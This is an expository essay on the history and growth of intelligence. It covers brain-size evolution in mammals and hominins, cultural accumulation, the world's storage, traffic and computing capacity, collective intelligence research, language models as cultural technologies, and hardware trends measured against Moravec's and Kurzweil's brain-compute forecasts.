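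Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024) ran the best test so far, in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*. They used the brain and body masses of 1,504 mammal species and allowed for the curved baseline. They estimated how fast relative brain size had changed on each branch of the mammal family tree, then added up the total change along the path from the common ancestor to each living species. If relative brain size had been as likely to shrink as to grow, the species that had changed most would include as many small-brained animals as large-brained ones. If it had tended to grow, the species that had changed most would have the largest brains for their size.

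When Venditti and colleagues looked at each order of mammals separately, they found a trend only in rodents, carnivores and primates. The other mammals together showed none, although the result had at first seemed to show a push in mammals generally. The trend was by far the strongest in primates. Their brains grew along more than 80% of branches, while their bodies grew along fewer than 65%. The primate trend also passes McShea's test of comparing descendants with their ancestors. On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size changed 23 times as fast as the background rate for mammals.

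Evolution therefore seems to have favored larger brains in primates, and Venditti and colleagues think it did so for more than 55 million years. They don't know why, but possible causes include social life, diet, longer growth before birth, and the use of hands guided by sight.

*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019) compared four models of how relative brain size evolved in hominins. The model that combined a direction with acceleration scored best, and a pure random walk scored worst. But a model with acceleration and no direction scored nearly as well as the best one, so the evidence that change sped up is stronger than the evidence that it had a preferred direction.

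In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) studied 285 fossil skulls, repeating their analysis a thousand times with different dates, body weights and family trees. They found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in the more recent ones. After allowing for body size, they found no additional trend from one species to the next. This counts against a single constant pressure toward larger brains, and they consider it consistent with feedback between brain size and social life, culture, technology or language.

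*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) agrees with Püschel and colleagues that later hominins tended to have larger brains, but disagrees about how the growth happened. It finds long periods without change in the same fossil record and considers them hard to reconcile with steady growth within species. The analysis by Püschel and colleagues is more systematic, though many species have too few skulls to show a trend on their own.

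### Clever animals on other branches

We can avoid relying only on our own lineage by looking at convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits independently. Mussini has collected many examples. New Caledonian crows make hooked probes to fish for food and pass their designs on to other crows. Goffin's cockatoos make sets of tools and use them in sequence. Early relatives of elephants had an EQ of about 0.2, and elephants today have an EQ about ten times as high. Dolphins reach an EQ of 4 to 5, higher than any ape except humans, and in the past 10 million years relative brain size grew faster in some dolphin lineages than in hominins.

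The most striking case is the octopus, whose last common ancestor with vertebrates probably had no brain. Yet octopuses solve puzzles, and one species carries shells to use later as a shelter. Mussini argues that their cleverness evolved long after that ancestor lived. Intelligence of this kind seems to have evolved mostly in roughly the last 100 million years, and in mammals and birds mostly in the last 40 million.

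These cases show that intelligence can evolve outside the primates, but not that evolution as a whole tends toward it. If EQ changes at random in a growing number of lineages, several will reach high values, and most of those will be recent. EQ can also rise for reasons that have little to do with selection for intelligence. Parrots reached high values partly because their bodies got smaller, while crows' bodies got larger and their brains grew even faster.

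Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, denies that human-like intelligence is convergent. *[LINK] On the unlikelihood of intelligent life*, a forum post, quotes a geographical version of the argument. New Zealand, Madagascar, India and South America were isolated for tens of millions of years, and in each, evolution produced nothing more human-like than what it started with.

Large brains and tool use have also evolved outside the human lineage. Monkeys in South America evolved large brains for their body size independently of those in Africa and Asia, and the capuchins among them use tools. In New Zealand, a parrot called the kea sets off baited traps with sticks. Only the human lineage has produced open-ended cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on the inventions of the last. We can infer very little from a single case about how likely that was.

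Brains also became relatively smaller in some extinct relatives of the elephants, and brain size in bats as a group has changed very slowly, perhaps because of the demands of flight. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) adds that large-brained mammals face a higher risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. It also observes that the longest-lived lineages have nothing like general intelligence. Long survival is only one way to judge a trait, and this comparison doesn't prove that intelligence is harmful, but it does undermine the idea that bigger brains are an all-purpose improvement that natural selection favors wherever it can.

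### Looking back from humans

Any species that can ask about the history of intelligence must belong to a lineage in which every step toward intelligence happened, however improbable those steps were. Mussini calls this an observer selection effect. Because of it, we can learn almost nothing about how often brains grow from the growth of our own ancestors' brains.

Lineweaver describes a related mistake in choosing what to measure. Jerison identified the feature that makes humans unusual, high EQ, and then plotted it through time. Lineweaver imagines doing the same with a "nose quotient" for an animal with an exceptionally large nose. Its ancestors had smaller noses, so a chart of nose quotient would rise steadily toward the present, but nobody would conclude that evolution tends toward large noses. Almost any extreme feature would give a similar curve, because it evolved from something less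 extreme.

The oldest form of this objection is that evolution is a branching tree, not a ladder. Moravec's milestones run from worms through fish and amphibians to apes and people, using living hagfish and salamanders in place of extinct ancestors. But today's fish have been evolving for as long as we have, and most show no sign of becoming another kind of animal. Each milestone also moves to a new group, generally the one that leads toward us, and leaves out all the relatives whose brains stayed the same size or shrank.

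These objections are strong against a chart that leads up to humans, but weaker against evidence that would look the same without us. If we removed every hominin from the data, dolphins, elephants, parrots and crows would still have much larger relative brains than their early ancestors. The study by Venditti and colleagues also tested every order for a trend, rather than starting with the largest-brained species and working backward. Their result for primates is therefore much better evidence than Moravec's list. Some bias remains because humans, who have large brains, chose brain size as the trait to measure.

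### What a passive trend leaves standing

Even if the growth of the largest brains since the Cambrian was entirely passive, Tyler could still say that the most capable animals have become more capable and that humans occupy no special point on the scale. Passive growth is a random walk, and nothing about a random walk makes it stop at its current maximum. Jerison and colleagues found that the neocortex levels off at about 80% of the brain's surface, but they saw no similar leveling in brain size, although there may be physical limits at larger sizes.

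The trajectory argument depends on a cause of past growth that will continue to operate, and a passive trend has none beyond variety and time. From such a trend, we would expect the largest brain to double in size again in perhaps 15 million years, provided that animals keep diversifying, but that doesn't help us predict the progress of computers. The more passive the growth of brains was, the less it resembles the deliberate improvement of computers, and the less reason there is to put the two on one curve.

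A stronger version of the argument would start much later, with the primates or even the hominins, where the evidence for a push toward larger brains is good and feedback between brains and culture is at least plausible. It would lose the half-billion-year record but gain a mechanism like the one Tyler describes in technology. It would also rest mainly on one branch of the evolutionary tree, which we would have chosen anyway because it is our own.

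Even in humans, brain size is the wrong thing to extrapolate. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the average human brain peaked at about 1,499 milliliters in the late Paleolithic and has shrunk since. People took up farming, invented writing and built computers after that peak, so larger brains cannot explain those advances.

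## Language, writing and the internet as shared intelligence

If larger brains do not explain farming, writing and computers, the obvious alternative is that people learned to store knowledge outside any one person's head and pass it on. Long division was an advanced skill in medieval Europe, but ten-year-olds with much the same brains now learn it.

Evans and colleagues see this pattern in the whole history of intelligence. They argue that each earlier leap created a larger social unit of thought rather than upgrading individual brains. In their account, primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, and language let people accumulate knowledge without having to rediscover it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved some coordination into records and institutions. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the wider economy.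 AI extends the sequence because language models learn from the writing these societies left behind and people now work in mixed teams with AI agents.

The early part of this history is doubtful. The rapid growth of hominin brains looks very much like an upgrade to individual brains. The claim about primates rests on Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, which links a larger neocortex to life in larger groups. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) tested this link in more than 140 species and found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did. The account fits the last ten thousand years much better, because societies grew during that time without any growth in brain size.

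### The cultural ratchet

The psychologist Michael Tomasello called the accumulation of knowledge across generations the cultural ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way. Someone improves a tool, others copy it accurately enough for the improvement to survive, and the next inventor starts from there. Tomasello argued that other apes also invent things but rarely copy each other's inventions well enough to build on them.

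The ratchet can slip, and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich worked out when it should, in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few turn out better through luck or insight. The average skill changes in each generation by:

Δz = β(0.577 + ln N) − α

- N is the number of people who learn from one another, and ln N is its natural logarithm.
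- α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, so it is larger for harder skills.
- β is how much the copies vary.

Skill improves only if N is large enough to make the result positive. This takes about 600 people if α is 7 times β, and about 4,500 if α is 9 times β. A small population can therefore keep simple skills but lose difficult ones.

In the model, the gain in skill per generation depends on the logarithm of the population, so each doubling of the population adds the same amount to that gain. If the population grew exponentially, the gain per generation would rise steadily and skill would grow roughly with the square of time, which is accelerating but far slower than exponential growth. The model's units of skill are arbitrary, so this is only a guide to how the mechanism behaves.

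Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia at the end of the last ice age. Its few thousand inhabitants later stopped making bone tools and catching fish. Critics reply that the Tasmanians may have dropped things they no longer needed. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the kinds of fishing and shellfish-gathering tools in ten island societies. Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool. Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds, which is 250 times as many people but only about five and a half times as many kinds of tool.

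Experiments support the mechanism. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. The larger groups were better at preserving the designs and improved them more often. But in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the historical evidence is weak, partly because studies of hunter-gatherers often found no link between population size and the complexity of tools. Larger connected populations can probably sustain more complex skills, but researchers still dispute how much of human history this explains.

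### How much the world stores, sends and computes

The internet connects far more people than any earlier network. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use it, or 76% of the world's population. At today's population, the number of users can grow by only about a third. People who say the internet is still growing exponentially usually measure the information that passes through machines.

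Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity*, produced the standard estimates. They tracked 60 kinds of technology from 1986 to 2007, including books, vinyl records, televisions, phones and computer chips. To compare them, they converted text, sound and pictures into the number of bytes each would take up after the best possible compression. They measured computing in instructions per second. The doubling times below follow from their growth rates:

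| Capacity | Growth per year, 1986–2007 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| One-way broadcasting | 7% | 10 years |
| Storage | 25% | 3.1 years |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 2.8 years |
| Computing on general-purpose machines | 61% | 1.5 years |
| Computing on specialized chips | 86% | 1.1 years |

Storage grew from 2.6 exabytes to 309 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion billion bytes), and computing grew from 730 trillion instructions per second to 196 billion billion. The world economy grew by about 6% a year over the same period.

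These figures measure only equipment and traffic. Hilbert and López counted every storage device as if it were full, and did not separate unique information from copies. Television made up more than 93% of everything people communicated through technology in 2007, while phones and the internet together made up less than 3%. General-purpose computers provided only 3% of computing capacity by then. The largest share came from graphics chips, which mainly drew images on screens.

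Later estimates are hard to combine with this series. *Information Quantity* (Hilbert, 2018) put storage at 4,600 exabytes, or 4.6 zettabytes, in 2014. That implies growth of 47% a year after 2007, almost twice the earlier rate, but Hilbert used a different mix of sources for those years. The market research firm IDC, quoted in Digitalisation World's *Data storage crisis ahead?*, counted 6.7 zettabytes in 2020 and forecast growth of 19.2% a year. Together, Hilbert's 2014 figure and IDC's 2020 figure imply growth of only about 6% a year between those dates. Growth probably did not rise and then fall as sharply as these estimates imply.

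Internet traffic has a more consistent recent record. According to ITU's *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025), fixed networks carried 7.3 zettabytes in 2025 and mobile networks carried 1.5. Since 2021, fixed traffic has grown by 16% a year and mobile traffic by 19%. Both rates are well below the 28% that Hilbert and López found for telecommunication, although their figure covers a wider range of technologies. The growth is still exponential, but these figures don't suggest that it is speeding up.

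### Bytes in computers and in cells

*Information in the Biosphere* (Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp, 2016) compares digital storage with DNA. All the cells on Earth contain roughly 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs of DNA, equivalent to 1.3 × 10^37 bytes. The world's devices stored about 5 × 10^21 bytes in 2014, less than a trillionth of a percent of that total. The paper calculates that digital storage would catch up in about 110 years if it kept growing by 30% to 38% a year. Catching up that soon requires 38% growth; it would take about 135 years at 30%, and about 200 at IDC's 19.2%.

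They think digital technology is changing how life stores and copies information, not just how much of it there is, as earlier transitions in evolution did when, for example, DNA took over from RNA. People and machines might merge into a kind of superorganism, or biological and digital information might compete. In a popular version, *Not so science fiction after all, the internet could out-evolve humanity* (2016), they urge readers to think of the internet "as an organism that can evolve".

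Bytes are a poor measure of intelligence. Hilbert and López put the DNA in one adult's body at around 10^22 bytes, more than all human devices stored in 2007. However, a single set of 3 billion base pairs takes up only about 750 megabytes, and nearly all of the total comes from repeating that set about 60 trillion times. Computers are full of duplicates too, and in the evolutionary comparison, copying counts as success. A video that a billion people download is therefore a successful replicator, even if nobody learns anything from it.

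Traffic is no better as a measure of intelligence. Bacteria and other simple cells appear to exchange far more information than the internet does, yet few people would call them more intelligent. *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* (Lingam, Frank and Balbi, 2023) estimates how much they exchange through chemical signals by multiplying 7 × 10^29 cells by 6 neighbors each, by the 0.4% of cells that are signaling at any moment, and by a ten-thousandth of a bit per second. The result is about 1.7 × 10^24 bits per second, roughly a billion times the internet's traffic in 2022. Two of those inputs are very uncertain, but even an error of a factor of a thousand would leave the cells far ahead. The paper finds that the internet would overtake them around 2113 if traffic kept growing by 26% a year. At ITU's recent growth rates, that would happen around 2160.

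Computing is closer to thinking, since it transforms information, but counting operations can also mislead. UC Davis' *Our Cyborg Future* quotes Hilbert and López, who compared the 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second that the world's general-purpose computers could perform in 2007 with the 10^17 nerve impulses per second of one human brain. By that count, the computers matched about 64 brains. Yet nobody had written a program that could hold a sensible conversation, even with all that hardware.

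### The global brain

Another way to include the internet in the trajectory is to claim that the network itself thinks. In 1938, H. G. Wells called for a "World Brain", a constantly updated encyclopedia open to everyone. The modern version comes largely from Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, who describes all the people on Earth and the technology that connects them as one adaptive network. He compares web pages to ideas and links to associations between them. On this view, the network thinks when a problem spreads along its links until it reaches a person or program that can deal with it, and learns when useful links grow stronger.

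In the mid-1990s, Heylighen and Johan Bollen built a small working example. They started with 150 common English nouns, randomly linked, and asked visitors to click on the word that seemed most related to the one on the screen. Software strengthened each link that people used. If someone went from one word to a second and then to a third, the software also strengthened a direct link from the first to the third. The random links gradually turned into sensible associations that no single visitor had designed.

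This is a kind of learning, and it makes the global brain more than a metaphor. But every sensible association in the network came from a person who already knew what the words meant. The network usefully collected and organized those judgments, much as search engines do when they rank pages by the links people have made. To show that a network has its own intelligence, researchers would have to give it problems and find that the results depend on how its members are connected as well as on how clever they are. Psychologists have tried this with small groups.

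### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They asked whether groups have something like g, the general factor in individual test scores. In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiations. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor explained 43% of the variation in scores. That factor also predicted how well the groups later played checkers against a computer.

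The second study used 152 groups of two to five people and found a similar factor. Across both studies, this factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the cleverest member's intelligence (0.19). It was higher in groups whose members could read emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and in groups where everyone contributed fairly equally to the conversation. If this is right, connecting people well can give a group ability that is not simply the sum of its members' abilities.

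Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta got very different results in *Smart groups of smart people* (2017). In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and equal turn-taking made no difference. Also in 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalyzed the original data and several later studies, and found little support for a general factor. A team led by Christoph Riedl and including Woolley responded with *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), which pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and the way members worked together predicted it better than individual skill did.

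The pooled data make it likely that some groups are generally better than others, but the role of individual intelligence is unsettled. The factor also compares small groups with each other, so it cannot show how a network of billions compares with a person, or whether adding connections makes a group more capable.

More connections can make a group's judgment worse. For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as crime figures. When the students could see one another's answers and revise their own, their answers converged and they grew more confident, but the group became no more accurate. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that estimates improved when everyone in the network had equal influence,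 but that a few central people could lead the others to worse estimates.

Derex and Boyd found a similar problem with invention in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016). Groups of six combined ingredients to make virtual medicines, and the best recipes required discoveries from two separate lines of development. In fully connected groups, everyone soon copied the same promising line and neglected the other. Groups whose members had fewer contacts at a time explored both lines and eventually did better. This complicates the link between connected populations and complex skills, because contact spreads good ideas but also reduces the variety that new ones come from. The internet could have either effect, and we can't tell which is stronger from figures for users or traffic.

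### From the web to language models

The case for including the internet in the trajectory is stronger if it is treated as a cause of modern AI. Developers train language models to predict text, and the web supplied trillions of words in a form that computers could read. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) emphasize that the models depend on this supply, as well as on the many thousands of people who rate their answers. The web could not have existed without writing, and language models of the present kind could not have existed without the web. The trajectory argument often lacks this kind of causal connection between one stage and the next.

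Farrell and colleagues nevertheless reject the idea that the models are minds. They compare them with print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for instance, compresses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, but nobody thinks the price understands the economy. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter draws on the work of many earlier letter writers. Cosma Shalizi, a co-author who blogs as CRS (2025), calls language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

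Farrell and colleagues mainly argue that new knowledge comes from acting on the world, revising beliefs that turn out to be wrong, and setting new goals, as people and other animals do. A model trained on text can pass on the results, but they say imitation would be pointless if nobody innovated. They accept that a future artificial system could have these abilities, but deny that making language models bigger will produce one. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi repeated that it is a "category error" to see the models as self-motivated agents in the making. They date the Singularity to the Industrial Revolution, which is surprisingly close to Tyler's view that the explosion is already under way.

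This account explains well how language models got their abilities, but it is much less convincing about their limits. The groundbreaking mathematics that OpenAI reports from its recent models was not in their training text. Reinforcement learning also rewards a model for right answers, however it reaches them, so the model can discover methods that were not in its training text either. People also get most of what they know from their culture, so if depending on other people's work disqualified something from being a mind, it would disqualify most people too.

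James Evans co-wrote both the paper that calls these models cultural technologies and the one that announces an intelligence explosion. The two positions are compatible if the exploding intelligence belongs to the whole society of people and machines. That reading would support the claim that an explosion is under way but, like Tyler's version, would leave no separate human intelligence for machines to overtake.

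### Societies of thought

Evans and colleagues go further and claim that a single AI model already contains a kind of society. Their evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with their own work. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems to two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models built from the same starting points. They then used another AI model to search the written reasoning for signs of conversation, such as asking and answering questions, changing perspective and disagreeing.

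The reasoning models showed these signs far more often, even after the researchers controlled for text length. DeepSeek-R1's answers contained questions and replies about 35 percentage points more often than those of its ordinary counterpart. In a chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included an objection to its own assumption about which molecule was reacting, while the ordinary model went straight to a wrong answer.

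To find out whether the conversation helps, Kim and colleagues altered a smaller model while it was working. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognizable meaning. They strengthened a feature that is active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and gave the model 1,024 puzzles that involve combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised the model's accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

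The doubling depends heavily on the choice of feature. When Kim and colleagues strengthened randomly chosen conversational features, accuracy improved by only about 4 percentage points more than with random features unrelated to conversation. Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its results nearly six more times per puzzle. Perhaps the model benefited from stopping to look for mistakes, and "Oh!" is simply what people write when they find one. In their statistical analysis, Kim and colleagues attribute part of the gain to such habits, but most of it to a direct effect of the feature.

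They also trained small models with 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. One solved almost none of the number puzzles at first and received rewards only for correct answers and the right format. After 250 rounds of training, it solved about 58%, and its reasoning included more questions and disagreements, although nobody had rewarded these. Other models first studied worked solutions, written either as a dialogue or as a monologue. After 40 rounds, the model trained on dialogues solved about 38% of the puzzles, and the one trained on monologues solved 28%. In a second family of models, the scores after 150 rounds were 40% for dialogues and 18% for monologues.

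This is good evidence that a conversational style helps small models learn to solve such puzzles. In the first family, however, a model that had studied no worked solutions eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues. Evans and colleagues write that conversation "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models. Kim and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the social structure of the reasoning "might not be epiphenomenal", meaning it may be more than a side effect. They also decline to say whether a model simulates a group of people or a single mind that argues with itself.

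The second possibility fits the evidence just as well. One person can question their own reasoning, as when they think "wait, that can't be right." Models learn from text in which people argue and correct one another, so it is not surprising that they adopt the same style when it helps them find mistakes. This supports the claim that AI inherited useful habits of reasoning from human culture, but it does not show that intelligence can grow only by forming larger societies.

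## The growth of computing power

AI models run on chips, and the speed and price of computing have been tracked for longer than performance on any test of machine ability. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil based forecasts on that record, arguing that computers were getting exponentially faster and cheaper, so machines would at some point match the computing power of the human brain and then exceed it.

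### What to count

Engineers count computing power in operations per second, where an operation is usually a single addition or multiplication. For AI, the common yardstick is Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022, which performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The pace of growth depends on whether we ask what a dollar buys, what a unit of energy runs, how much hardware exists, or how much computing goes into training one model. The rates below come from three Epoch AI publications, *Trends in AI*, *What you need to know about AI chips* and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026):

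| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second per dollar | 1.49 times | 1.7 years | 2023–2025 |
| Calculations per unit of energy | 1.4 times | 2 years | Long-run average |
| Total capacity of all AI chips sold | 3 times | 8 months | 2025 |
| Computing used to train the largest language models | 5 times | 5 months | Since 2020 |

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, though several million of those were probably not yet installed. This total is likely to grow more slowly from now on. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, and total capacity cannot grow faster than quarterly sales for long. Epoch AI sees some signs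 of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

The computing power used for training has grown fastest, by a factor of roughly 10,000 since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025.

### Moore's law and what took over

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components manufacturers could most cheaply fit on a chip had doubled every year. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Moore's law concerns only the number of components, which has kept pace with that forecast. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and Nvidia's Blackwell chip had 208 billion in 2024, an average of one doubling every two years. But part of that growth comes from making chips bigger. Blackwell consists of two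 joined pieces of silicon whose combined area is more than a hundred times that of Intel's chip.

For decades, smaller transistors were also faster. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained in 1974 that smaller transistors need less voltage and current, so engineers could pack more of them into the same area and switch them faster without overheating the chip. This stopped working around 2005 because transistors had become so small that they leaked current even when switched off, and lowering the voltage further made the leakage worse. The clock speed of Intel's processors rose from 5 million cycles per second in 1978 to 3.8 billion in 2004, but has not doubled in the two decades since.

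Designers could no longer make one processor much faster, so they put many side by side. Graphics chips already worked this way, and they suited neural networks, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers in steps that can run at the same time. Nvidia then added tensor cores, circuits that do only this kind of multiplication. Designers also shortened the numbers from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and each halving roughly doubled the speed. Epoch AI estimates that a chip's raw speed grows by around 20% a year. With tensor cores and shorter numbers included, machine learning performance per chip has grown by about 60% a year since 2015. The gains from shorter numbers are nearly used up, since a number needs at least one bit.

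The 49% annual gain in performance per dollar doesn't come from using lower-precision numbers. Epoch AI multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so halving the bits and doubling the speed leaves the score unchanged. Nvidia's GB300 does 200 times the work of its P100 by this measure and costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, so it does 37 times as much work per dollar. The growth rate varies with the period measured. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Since the early 2010s, it has doubled about every 2.5 years.

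These figures also describe the peak speed on a chip's data sheet. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. Peak speed can therefore understate how much useful work the hardware does.

### Moravec's and Kurzweil's charts

Moravec and Kurzweil each charted how much computing a fixed sum of money bought from about 1900 onward. Their charts run from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to microchips. Kurzweil found that the doubling time had shrunk from three years before 1950 to one year by the late 1990s, and treated this as an example of the law of accelerating returns. The economist William Nordhaus compiled a similar series in 2007 and found a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War.

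To predict when computers would match the brain, Moravec and Kurzweil each estimated how many operations per second the brain performs. Moravec's 1998 article *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* starts from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions per second. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second on each connection, and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

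We can now check their dates. By Epoch's measure, a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. At 16 bits per operation, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10^13 operations per second.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 operations per second for $10 million before 2010 | Virginia Tech built such a machine in 2003 for about $5 million |
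| Moravec, 1998: 10^14 in cheap machines in the 2020s | $1,000 bought about 90% of this at the end of 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 1999: 2 × 10^16 in a supercomputer around 2010 | Supercomputers reached it in 2012 or 2013 |
| Kurzweil, 1999: 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 around 2020 | $1,000 bought less than half a percent of this at the end of 2025 |

Moravec's forecast was fairly accurate if we count operations on specialized chips. The main processor of a desktop computer still reaches only about a hundredth of his figure.

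Kurzweil's last prediction failed partly because he set a target 200 times higher than Moravec's and partly because he expected too short a doubling time. He reasoned that $2,000 worth of neural network chips performed 2 billion calculations per second in 1997, and that 23 yearly doublings would match the brain by 2020. By the end of 2025, $2,000 bought about 1.75 × 10^14 operations per second. That is only 16 doublings in 28 years, or one every 1.7 years. At that pace, the computing power Kurzweil estimated for the brain will cost $1,000 around 2039, or around 2035 if 4-bit numbers are precise enough.

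The charts therefore got the direction right and the acceleration wrong. The doubling time did not keep shrinking after the 1990s.

### How much computing a brain does

A brain doesn't add and multiply numbers one step at a time, so the real question is how many operations a computer would need in order to do what a brain does. Joseph Carlsmith examined the main ways of answering it in a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. One of them counts signals:

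1. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons.
2. A neuron fires somewhere between once in ten seconds and once a second on average, so about 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second.
3. Imitating the effect of one signal might take between 1 and 100 operations.
4. Multiplying these gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, which is one H100.

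Estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain differ mostly because researchers disagree about how much biological detail matters. If a synapse only passes on a weighted signal, one operation per signal may be enough. If a neuron's branches do their own computations, or if slow chemical changes matter from moment to moment, a computer has to imitate those too. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating a brain would take about 10^18 operations per second at the level of firing neurons, 10^22 with detailed electrical behavior and 10^25 with the cell's chemistry.

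A physical limit suggests that the highest of these figures overstate the brain's own work. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase no more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. A simulation that needs 10^25 operations uses most of them to imitate chemistry, much as a detailed simulation of a pocket calculator would take far more computing than the sums the calculator performs.

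With exponential growth, even these large ratios correspond to a modest number of years. The range from 10^13 to 10^17 is a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years, it takes 23 years to grow that much. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year, a rate that multiplies it by 10,000 in less than six years. An error of this size hardly affects a prediction that computers will eventually match the brain, but it can make a prediction of the decade wrong.

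The same uncertainty applies to existing hardware. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could do the work of 20 million brains if one brain needs 10^15 operations per second, 2 billion at the low end of Carlsmith's range, and 200,000 at the high end. It is just as unclear whether chips have caught up with the brain in energy efficiency. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 operations per second per watt. The brain is about 36 times as efficient as the H100 if it does 10^15 operations per second, but less efficient if it does 10^13.

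A machine with the brain's computing power would also need training to match the brain's abilities. A brain doing 10^15 operations per second would perform about 10^24 in its first 30 years, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many. Either today's models learn much less efficiently than people do, or the estimate for the brain is too low.

### The price of a given test score

Hardware alone is a poor measure of ability, so Epoch AI has also measured the cost of reaching a given level of ability. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell by about 47% each quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games.

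Roodman and Bye's best example is a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science. OpenAI's o3 reached it in January 2025 for 30 cents a question, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so less than 18 months later for four hundredths of a cent, about 725 times cheaper. At the average rate, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months. Prices fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only about 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge more for a new ability until competitors catch up. Part of the fall therefore probably comes from shrinking profit margins, and the rest from better technology.

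Better chips account for little of the decline in AI prices, since their performance per dollar grows only 1.49-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It tried to separate out the effects of competition and hardware, and attributed about a threefold annual gain to better algorithms. That is twice the gain from chips, and charts of hardware prices don't include it.

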